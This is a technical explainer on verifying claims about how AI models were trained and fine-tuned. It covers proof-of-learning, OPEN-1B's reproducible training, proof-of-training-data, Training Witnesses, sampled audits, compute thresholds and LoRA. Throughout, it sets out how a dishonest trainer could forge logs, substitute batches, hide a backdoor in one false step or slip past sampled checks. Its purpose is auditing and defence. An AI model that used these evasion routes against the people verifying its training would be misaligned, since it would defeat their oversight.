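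Physical attacks are a serious concern because a company that wants to deceive a verifier about its own servers can open them up. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on a company website, notes that the declared protection of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Flaws in the protected software are easier to repair because the manufacturer can issue an update and verifiers can refuse reports from older versions.

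Anthropic's design also limits the damage by letting only a small loader program handle decrypted data, and the loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic is exploring key servers run by independent parties who check the code themselves, and it urges chip makers to build the root of trust into the accelerator.

A TEE adds little overhead to the computation, and a provider can combine it with sampling. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results as it trains and later repeats sampled blocks inside trusted hardware. The system adds 11 to 36% to the training time.

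### Assumptions, costs and disclosure

| Method | What the verifier assumes | Cost to the prover | Cost to the verifier | What others must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The hash functions or elliptic curves are secure, and the software checks the intended relation | 41–50 times the computation for a reply (Solberg); thousands of times for a fine-tuning step (Xia and colleagues) | 19–56 seconds on one processor core for Solberg's proofs; less in some other systems | Only the public statement, if the proof is zero knowledge; otherwise some internal values and encoded weights too |
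| Re-execution with a referee | At least one provider is honest, and all machines produce identical bits | At least two full runs, plus about 1–5% more in a dispute | Comparing hashes and at most one operation | The model and the data, to every provider and in part to the referee |
| Sampled replay | The sample was unpredictable when the company fixed its records, and enough steps are bad for a sample to find one | Saving and hashing checkpoints; slower execution if the bits must match | Recomputing the sampled steps from the nearest checkpoint | Training states and data batches, to the auditor |
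| Statistical fingerprint | Cheating shifts the values by more than honest rounding does | Very small | Running the model on the text under test | The weights, to the verifier |
| TEE | The chip maker, the approved code and often the data centre are trustworthy | Small | Checking a signature and comparing hashes | The approved code, to whoever reviews it; the weights can stay encrypted outside the protected environment |

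## Proving that a declared training run produced the weights

The company's first claim is that training on its declared data produced the model. Arun and colleagues treat training as a machine that moves from state to state: each state holds the weights and the optimiser's running values, and each training step turns one state into the next. A verifier has to follow this chain from the starting weights to the released file. The rules for each step come from the *training specification*, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data, the code, the optimiser settings and the random seeds. With S for a state, B for a batch of data and T for one complete training step, the relation has four conditions:

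1. S₀ is the starting state that the specification prescribes.
2. Bᵢ is the batch that the specification selects from the committed dataset for step i.
3. Sᵢ = T(Sᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ) for every step i from 1 to N.
4. The weights in the last state, S_N, are the weights in the released file.

The public statement contains commitments to the specification, the dataset and the released file. The intermediate states and batches form the witness, although a trainer may publish them. The training step T includes the forward pass, the backward pass, the optimiser update and the machine's rounding.

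### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A model with a single weight w is enough to show why the relation needs every part. The weight starts at 1, and the optimiser keeps a running value m that starts at 0. The dataset contains two numbers, 3 and 0, and the gradient for a number x is w − x. Each step replaces m with half its old value plus the gradient, then subtracts 0.1·m from the weight.

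| Step | Number | Gradient | New m | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.18 |

An honest company releases the weight 1.18. Suppose it would rather release 5.

The company can make a weight of 5 pass the check on step 2 if its commitments cover the weights but not m. It truthfully gives the verifier the weight 1.2 and the number 0, but falsely gives the old value of m as −78.4. The new m is then −38, the new weight is 5, and the arithmetic is correct. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running values for every weight, so a prover who committed only to the weights could explain almost any change to them.

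The learning rate, here 0.1, usually changes during a run according to a schedule. If the relation leaves out the schedule, the company can set the rate to 0 for step 2 and release the weight 1.2. The record would then list the number 0 as training data, although that number had no effect on the model. The specification must include any rule for skipping batches for the same reason.

The order of the examples matters too. Training on 0 first and 3 second gives 1.06, so a commitment to the dataset alone would let two different weights pass. An attacker can exploit this freedom when the dataset is large. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) cites a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that an attacker who controls only the order can slow or stop learning, or teach the model behaviour that is absent from the data. The attacker picks examples whose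 combined gradient is close to the one it wants.

The order of the training data usually comes from a random seed, as do the starting weights. A trainer who can choose the seed afterwards can look for one that gives a convenient result. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this within the run, but the trainer may still have done other runs with other seeds without disclosing them.

The starting state needs its own check because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a random start. Jia and colleagues therefore test statistically whether the starting weights look random. In their experiments, the test detected training in a small image network after seven steps on average, and in a larger one after a single step. If the specification gives a seed and an exact method for generating the weights, the verifier can regenerate them. A run that starts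 from an existing model needs a proof for that model as well, and so on back to a random start.

Condition 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the company could carry out every step correctly and then publish a different file. If an honest company converts the weights to a more compact number format before release, the relation has to include the conversion.

### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning was an early attempt to check such a chain without cryptographic proofs. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which examples it used at each step, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so nobody else can later present the log as their own. The trainer can withhold a private dataset until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the signatures prevent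 the trainer from inventing the data afterwards.

The verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training steps up to the next set, and accepts if the distance between its result and the logged weights is below a tolerance δ. To save work, it repeats only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training tends to take small steps, and that a forger's errors would be easiest to see in the large ones.

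Jia and colleagues needed a tolerance because of rounding. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image network, for 78,000 steps and expressed each error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of at most about 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, reduced this error to 0.57, but it slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. They concluded that a verifier could check short stretches but could not reproduce an entire run.

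Later work found that a log can pass this test without coming from honest training. Arun and colleagues describe proof-of-learning as a heuristic without rigorous guarantees and note that others have demonstrated many practical attacks on it. One weakness is that the rule for choosing steps is public, so a dishonest trainer knows that the verifier will ignore small changes. The tolerance is another, because a successful check shows only that the logged data could have produced the logged weights to within δ, and other data might have done so too. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* demonstrated this with logs in which substitute batches replaced the real ones. With such a log, an owner could deny having trained on an example it had used.

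How serious this is depends on the size of δ. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) found that such substitutions often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a step. A verifier who first measures the errors from honest repetition and sets δ no higher would therefore catch the existing forgeries, although someone may find a better forgery method.

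One option is to allow no error at all. Suliman and colleagues attribute this position to Baluta and colleagues, who proved that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues also asked whether any method could. For some networks, infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers give the same gradient, but a forged image must have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a batch that meets this constraint and gives the same gradient may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. They still consider zero tolerance unrealistic as a general rule, because a verifier often lacks the trainer's original hardware and so cannot avoid small differences.

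### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof covers every training step in exact arithmetic, so it needs neither the tolerance nor the sampling. In 2023, Garg and colleagues produced such proofs for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers to backpropagate through.

Kaizen (2024) proved training for VGG-11, a multi-layer image network, but each step took 15 minutes to prove, so a run of 80,000 steps would take more than two years. Liang and colleagues also mention a system that proves a training run met a privacy guarantee. It can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images.

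Proofs have since become faster, mainly for fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added weights. Akgül and colleagues prove each step of such fine-tuning in 17 to 31 seconds. Xia and colleagues report that a prover can also combine the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the whole run. The verifier then checks one short file, but the prover must still prove each step first.

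In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still called the cost of proving a large language model's full training prohibitive. The lowest overhead that Xia and colleagues measured for fine-tuning steps was 5,000 times. Even at that rate, a month-long run would take about 410 years to prove on the same machines. A prover could work on many steps at once, but the total computation would be the same.

### OPEN-1B

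Exact replay takes far less computation, but it works only if the verifier's hardware can reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had a trainer and an auditor carry out the same run and search for the point where their results diverged. The method produced identical results on three types of Nvidia processor for models of up to 117 million weights.

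OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, is about fourteen times larger. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, trained it on 400 billion tokens, using six machines with eight H100 processors each. The training itself took 27.8 days. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the tools for checking it. Gensyn released the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat a step on a single Nvidia processor, ordinary computer processor or Apple chip and expect exactly the same bits. To achieve this, Gensyn had to fix the arithmetic, the order of the data and the way the machines combine their gradients.

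RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every device, but that alone doesn't guarantee identical results. Many processors can compute a × b + c either in one operation that rounds once or in two operations that each round. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0.0021 if the processor rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds the product, 1.2321, to 1.23. Compilers choose differently for different chips, so RepOps always uses two operations.

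Processors also differ in how they handle extremely small numbers. Apple's graphics processors replace them with zero, while others keep them by default, so RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere. Each manufacturer's random number generator also produces a different sequence from the same seed. RepOps therefore computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, which gives the same number however a device divides the work.

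In ordinary training software, the order of the documents can depend on the number of processors. OPEN-1B uses a single stream of text that depends only on the training seed and the dataset's file lists. Seeded random number generators choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough to predict 4,096 tokens from the ones before them. With R processors, processor r reads the windows whose numbers leave remainder r when divided by R. Each training step uses the same windows regardless of the number of processors.

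**The gradient sums.** For most of the run, each of the 48 processors worked through six small batches per step and added up the gradients. The eight processors in each machine then combined their gradients in a fixed sequence. Between machines, the software added the six results g₀ to g₅ in this order:

((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅).

An auditor with one device simulates each processor in turn and groups the additions in the same way. Donaghy and colleagues found that an ordinary sum on one device came within about one part in 100 billion of the result from Nvidia's standard communication software, but the bits still differed. Dividing by 6 and multiplying by a rounded value of 1/6 can also give different last digits, so the trainers always multiply when computing averages.

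**The record.** After every step, the software hashes the batches, the weights, the optimiser's values and the gradients. The hashes aren't needed to make the run repeatable, but without them an auditor would have nothing to compare with between checkpoints. A replay then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor loads the full state from before the step and checks it against the published hash.
2. The replay software regenerates the step's windows from the seed and the dataset.
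3. It computes the gradients one small batch at a time and adds them in the recorded order.
4. It applies the optimiser, hashes the new state and compares the result with the published hash.

A match means that the recorded transition is correct to the last bit, which is a much stronger result than passing proof-of-learning's tolerance test. The earlier conclusion that nobody can reproduce a whole run also no longer holds, because it rested on hardware noise that RepOps eliminates.

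Because public checkpoints are available only every 100 steps, an auditor checking one step usually has to recompute some earlier steps too. Saving the weights and optimiser values takes about 16 gigabytes, so doing it after every step would have required 1.3 million gigabytes. On eight H100s, the software processed 42,100 tokens a second. At the same speed per GPU, one H100 would take about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 25 hours for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and a home computer would take longer.

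### The price of exact repetition

Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised PyTorch. On the six machines, PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and the OPEN-1B software 217,500. These figures exclude hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing, the OPEN-1B rate fell to 169,400 tokens a second, making PyTorch nearly seven times as fast. Most of the added time should be avoidable, because the trainers copied the state off the graphics processors to hash it and plan to hash it on those processors in future.

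The two programs also used different number formats. OPEN-1B does most of its multiplications with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit floating-point numbers. When both used 16 bits, PyTorch was almost nine times as fast. The 8-bit format made the run practical, but by the end the training loss had drifted about 0.2 from the PyTorch version's. Arun and colleagues had earlier measured an overhead of only about 60% for a model of similar size on a single older processor, so the overhead depends heavily on the hardware and on how well the competing software uses it.

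A factor of five or seven is small next to the thousands needed for a cryptographic proof, but it would still be prohibitive for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. Gensyn offset the increase partly by training on a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size.

### Finding one false step

For most of the run, each step used about 4.72 million tokens, so 400 billion tokens would take roughly 85,000 steps at that size. The exact count is 80,957 because the steps were smaller during the first 4 billion tokens and twice the usual size during the last 40 billion.

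Suppose one of these steps is false. The sampling formula from the discussion of replay then reduces to s/N, so the chance of finding the false step equals the share of steps that auditors check. They would have to check 72,862 different steps to have a 90% chance of finding it. If they chose steps at random without coordinating, they would repeat some of each other's work and need about 186,000 checks for the same chance. If 810 steps were false, or 1% of the run, about 230 checks would be enough.

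| False steps | Audits for a 90% chance, without repeats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72,862 |
| 100 | about 1,840 |
| 810 | about 230 |

A dishonest trainer needs to falsify only one training step to insert weights from a model trained on secret data. A crude substitution would probably show up as a sudden jump between two public checkpoints, but a small edit might not. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few training examples are enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

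Auditors can organise the work better by dividing the run at its checkpoints into 810 stretches, the last of them short. Replaying a stretch from one checkpoint to the next checks every step in it. Replaying 729 stretches gives the same 90% chance and would take one H100 about two years, or 729 H100s about a day. The total work is close to that of the original computation, so it makes sense to assign every stretch to someone.

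Gensyn's plan is for many independent auditors to share the steps in this way. "Fully auditable" means that people can check the steps, but the paper gives no count of the steps that outsiders have replayed. The trainers repeated some steps themselves when technical problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart from a checkpoint, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the software is reproducible on their own machines, but it does not replace an outside audit.

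A reader who combines auditors' reports without replaying the steps has to trust that the auditors actually ran them. The published hash is the answer a correct replay should give, so a lazy auditor could copy it and report a match without running anything. Auditors also depend on RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If the library contained a mistake, the replay would repeat it and the hashes would still match. A separate implementation of the specification would be a better check.

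The run ends in a single hash, which fixes the record so that Gensyn cannot alter it, but the replays have to show that the recorded steps are correct. Donaghy and colleagues claim too much when they write that the hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained exactly as declared.

The company in the example wants to keep its weights private, so it could open such a run only to an auditor it trusts. It has no affordable way to prove every step of a large model's training while keeping the weights and data secret.

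### Bad data, faithfully used

If auditors verified every training step from the random initialisation to the released weights, they would rule out training on undeclared documents, though the declared documents could still be harmful. Methods that need less computation, such as proof-of-training-data, give only statistical evidence that no undeclared documents were used. Proof-of-training-data tests for signs that checkpoints have memorised the batches they were just trained on.

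OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents from four public collections of web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text. Gensyn relied largely on the filters that the collections' makers had already applied. If a poisoned page in one of the collections passed those filters, OPEN-1B could have learned from it even if every training step was computed correctly.

Once somebody found the page, an investigator could use the record to work out which step used it, or whether the model ever saw it, because the seed determines the whole data stream. The run stopped after 89% of the data, so many documents had no effect on the model. Donaghy and colleagues similarly argue that auditing shows people which data to examine for bias, though it does not remove the bias.

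A correct training record is also not evidence that a model is good or safe. OPEN-1B has one of the most thoroughly documented training histories of any language model, but it scores only 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where random guessing would average 25%.

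## Proving what data and computing power a training run used

Many questions about a training run are narrow ones. A publisher may ask whether the company trained on its books, and a regulator may ask whether the run was large enough to bring extra legal duties. The company could answer without proving the whole run if it could prove one of four smaller claims:

- Inclusion: the run used a particular document.
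- Exclusion: the run did not use a particular document.
- No undeclared updates: nothing changed the weights except the declared steps.
- Compute limit: the run took no more than a stated number of operations.

### One entry or the whole record

Suppose the company published a Merkle root for the batch at every step. To prove that a document was included, it reveals the document and the path of hashes that places it in, say, step 40,000. The verifier can replay that step to confirm that the document contributed to the update. If the claim concerns the released model, the company must also show that the run continued from that step to the released weights. It does not have to reveal any other document.

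Exclusion is harder to prove because the document could be in any entry that hasn't been opened. The company can avoid opening every entry by sorting them by hash. If 42 and 58 are next to each other in the sorted list, a document whose hash is 50 cannot be in it. But the company may have trained on a document that it left off the list, so exclusion also depends on the claim that there were no undeclared updates at any point in the run.

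A training log that the verifier checks with a tolerance may not prove that a run left out a document, because a forger can substitute batches that omit it. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, choosing the substitutes with the closest gradients worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It failed for unusual examples because no combination of the others had a similar effect on the weights.

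### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) was an early attempt to check claims about language models' training data. The trainer gives its data, code and checkpoints to a trusted verifier, who looks for signs that the checkpoints came from that data.

The trainer must first derive its random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

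Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings, and r is a number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later removes a document, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. The trainer also cannot design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it does not know what the weights will be when training reaches that document.

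The verifier then relies on a model's tendency to briefly overfit to data it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues score this overfitting as the average loss on fresh validation text minus the loss on the document. Suppose both losses are 3.20 at one checkpoint. At the next, after the model has trained on the document, the loss on fresh text is still 3.20 but the loss on the document is 3.05. The score has risen from 0 to 0.15, and it will fall as training continues. If the score for a segment of data doesn't peak at the right checkpoint, the trainer probably skipped the data or invented the checkpoint.

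The same scores give an upper bound on how much data the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the 10% of validation texts whose scores rose least, then measures what share of the claimed training texts had scores that rose as little. Texts that the trainer skipped behave like validation texts, so about 10% of them should have scores that rose this little. If only 2% of the claimed texts do, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of them.

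When the verifier samples 1% of the data, these tests use 1.3% as much computation as the training run. Retraining any suspicious segments takes more computation. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests caught a record spliced together from two runs, because they found no sign that the model had memorized the data from before the splice. They also caught checkpoints made by averaging two others.

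Undeclared additions were harder to find, since the verifier cannot test for documents it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of computer code to one segment, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved noticeably further than in other segments, and retraining the segment exposed the addition. The method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot detect copyright violations or backdoors. It can support a claim that data was included and reveal large omissions, but it cannot show that a particular book was absent.

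### Training Witnesses

A verifier who wants to rule out undeclared updates needs evidence about every step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that produces it while the model trains. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch and short summaries of the weights and the optimiser's values.
2. It lets the training step run and records summaries of the result.
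3. It draws a random number that depends on these records. With a probability of 1%, it repeats the step from the old state and compares the results.
4. It signs the record and adds it to a chain.

The summaries at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so the trainer cannot swap the weights in between.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software hashes a smaller projection of them, which it computes by multiplying each weight matrix by a much narrower fixed matrix. For example, multiplying a row of three weights, (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), by the fixed column (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 0.9. If the trainer changes the first weight to 0.6, the product becomes 1.1 and the hash changes. To hide the change, the trainer has to alter another weight, for example by lowering the second to 0.3, which brings the product back to 0.9.

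With l fixed columns, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. During each replay, the software also directly compares one randomly chosen weight, which is more likely to catch a change that affects many weights.

If the trainer secretly uses a different batch, both the projections and the optimiser's values will normally differ, so replaying that step will reveal the substitution. The chance that k such steps all go undetected is then 0.99ᵏ.

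| False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |

In experiments, the software detected almost every insertion, removal or substitution large enough to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, so the replays had many chances to detect it. A trainer who put all of it into one step would have only a 1% chance of being caught.

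The proven guarantee is much weaker for a change that leaves the projections and the optimiser's values intact, because only comparing a single weight can detect it. If the trainer altered 1,000 of two billion weights in this way, the chance of detection at a 1% replay rate would be one in 200 million. Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes by optimising a 100-million-weight model to respond differently to chosen texts while trying to keep its projections fixed. The projections exposed every attempt they report. This is good evidence that their method of attack fails, though a better one may exist.

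To answer questions about data, the software also computes batch hashes by hashing every window of L consecutive tokens. With windows of three tokens and base 10, the sequence 4, 1, 7, 2 gives the hashes 417 and 172. The real system uses a larger base and keeps the remainder modulo a large prime. A verifier can hash the windows of a passage, such as a test question, and search the chain for them. This search can find a passage inside a longer document, which a hash of the whole document could not. It would miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

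Training data could also enter by other routes. A training program might contain the text of a book, so the software measures the size of the compiled program. The starting weights might come from a model already trained on the book. Liu and Sharma give the verifier these weights but make no claim about the weights' history, so a full exclusion claim needs separate evidence of where the weights came from.

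Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With their software running, the largest model, trained on two graphics processors, took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without it. This slowdown is far smaller than OPEN-1B's fivefold one, but the verifier gets weaker evidence because the replays take place on the trainer's own computer and the verifier sees only the signed record of them.

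The proof therefore depends on the signing program, an obfuscated virtual machine that holds secret keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate it, extract its code or modify it. A trainer who could do any of these things could sign a record of a run that never happened. The trainer controls the computer's memory and storage, and some of the checking code runs in the same Python interpreter as the trainer's code. Liu and Sharma call their protection of that interpreter "best-effort".

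Their security proof assumes a stronger link, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The low overheads come from the obfuscated version, which may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models like the one Liu and Sharma have built. A regulator should be more cautious, because a large company has far more to gain from breaking the software.

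### Watching the network

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to put the witness outside the trainer's control. Their design, published in June 2026, is for the largest training runs and would keep the weights, the data and the model's architecture secret. Nobody has built it yet. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of operations. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
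2. The auditor picks some documents from the dataset. The company runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. At every later step, the graphics processors hash six tables of intermediate values in each layer. Devices on the cables between machines hash the traffic.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the final link in the chain of hashes and only then reveals the seed. The seed selects the steps, layers and table entries to check.
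5. The company repeats the selected steps from stored weights. It proves that the selected entries match the hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

This design would use a zkVM to check the model's original floating-point operations, including their rounding, whereas most proof systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sumcheck does not work directly on rounded sums, so the auditor has to sample table entries instead. If 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But a table for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion weights) can have 33 million entries, and if only one is wrong, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss it.

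Sampling the steps has the same weakness. Checking 1,000 of 100,000 steps would almost certainly expose a run in which 1% of the steps were false, but it would have only a 1% chance of exposing a run with only one false step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from making the computation repeatable. They measured a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100 processors, but only estimated the overhead of hashing. The slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's because the company repeats steps on the same kind of processor, so results don't have to be identical across different kinds.

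The measurement does not cover tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several processors and is common in large runs. The settings that make communication between those processors repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid this loss with custom software.

Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost $14,000. The suggested scheme combines 10 full-step proofs with thousands of smaller checks, and would cost about $326,000 in total for a $100 million run.

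They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but they list thirteen problems that researchers must solve first. The riskiest is proving a complete backward pass in the processors' own arithmetic, which nobody had done even for a transformer with a million weights. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Auditors would also need a way to tell cheating from hardware faults, which might corrupt 100 to 1,000 values in a run of this size.

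The design leaves out two methods important for current models. A *mixture-of-experts* model chooses a few of its many sub-networks for each token as it runs, so the specification cannot list the exact computation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, which do not exist when the company commits to its dataset. Proof-of-training-data also does not cover reinforcement learning, for the same reason. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline extensions for both methods but have not worked out the resources they would require.

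### Counting operations

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. If a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre).

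A common estimate for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because it computes gradients for the weights and also for the values that pass between layers. This makes six operations per weight and token.

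| Model | Weights | Tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues | 124 million | 8.8 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 million times smaller |
| OPEN-1B, counting its integer operations | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2,600 times smaller |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times larger |

A model with 405 billion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of weights the model uses for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of about 31.

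An auditor can also estimate compute from the hardware. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16,384 processors need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates as one way to check a declaration. If the cluster ran for much longer than the declared model required, the developer would need to explain why.

Providers currently report their own training compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or expecting to reach it, and must include their estimate and the method behind it. To enforce the rules, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission,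 2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would enforce a limit on computation by keeping a running total. Each proof adds the operations of its step to the total and fails if the new total exceeds the limit. A company could try to hide computation by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared, but the auditor has a way to detect each of these.

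- A wider model has larger weight matrices, so its commitments do not fit the declared shapes.
- A deeper model produces gradients and network traffic that do not match the declared number of layers.
- Extra data means that some steps use documents outside the committed dataset. If the company uses α times the declared data, Q random checks find this with a probability of 1 − α⁻Q (α to the power −Q). Two checks are enough for 99% if α is 10, seven if α is 2, and 49 if α is 1.1.
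- Extra steps produce extra exchanges between the machines, which the devices on the cables count.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs. A compute limit is cheaper to check than an exclusion claim because one hidden step barely changes the total, while one hidden document makes an exclusion claim false. The checks still rely on the network devices to rule out invented commitments.

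The compute used in one run may also differ from the legal total. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the count for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, includes the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the company used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁴ to distill it into a smaller one. Neither run crosses the threshold alone, but the smaller model's legal total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP does.

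### Runs that nobody declared

A proof about a declared run shows that this run met certain conditions, but a regulator may need to know that every run the company carried out met them. If the company trained a second model in another data centre, the proof about the first would remain valid, because its relation refers only to the committed specification and weights. Adding more checks to the declared run would not reveal the second.

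To rule out other runs, the regulator needs an account of the company's machines as well as its models. Suppose the cluster of 16,384 processors was available for 90 days and the declared run took 67. At the same speed, the remaining 23 days would allow another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company could have trained a second model above the threshold. Network devices could show what the cluster was doing during that time, but not what happened in a data centre the regulator didn't know about. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem from checking declared totals, and discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

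Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. If a company doesn't declare such a model, its declared compute total can be wrong. For example, if it distilled its released model from the undeclared one, auditors could verify every step of the distillation and still miss most of the compute.

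## Proving a fine-tuning job, by its steps or by its result

The company's second claim is that it fine-tuned the model for a client on the client's own examples. The job is far smaller than the original training run, and the client supplied the data, so it can commit to the dataset itself. It wants to know four things:

- The company started from the agreed base model.
- It trained on all of the client's examples.
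- It carried out every agreed step with the agreed settings.
- It added nothing, such as other data or further training.

A company hired to fine-tune a model could save money by using a smaller base model, shrinking the batches or skipping updates. It could also add a few training examples of its own to plant a backdoor. The client can ask for a proof of every step, replay some of the steps, or test the finished model.

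### The relation for LoRA

Companies often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base weights fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, for each large matrix it adapts. If W₀ is the base matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where α is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8. Then A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

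A single weight is enough to show a training step. Let the base weight be 2, a = 0.5, b = 0 and α = r, so the model starts with a weight of 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. If the gradient for the whole weight is −4, the gradient for b is −4 × 0.5 = −2 and the gradient for a is −4 × 0 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, b becomes 0.2 and a stays at 0.5. The model now uses a weight of 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1, while the base weight is still 2.

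The public statement contains commitments to the base weights, the client's dataset, the training specification and the final weights. The specification has to include α, r, the list of adapted matrices and the number of steps N. The relation then has five conditions:

1. The base weights match the agreed commitment and stay the same throughout.
2. A and B start at the values that the specification prescribes.
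3. Each batch is the one that the specification selects from the client's dataset.
4. Each step correctly computes the new A, B and optimiser values from the old ones.
5. After step N, W₀ + (α/r)·BA gives the final weights.

If the relation left out α, the company could train A and B correctly, set α to 0, and hand back the base model. If the relation left out N, the company could stop early or keep training on the same data.

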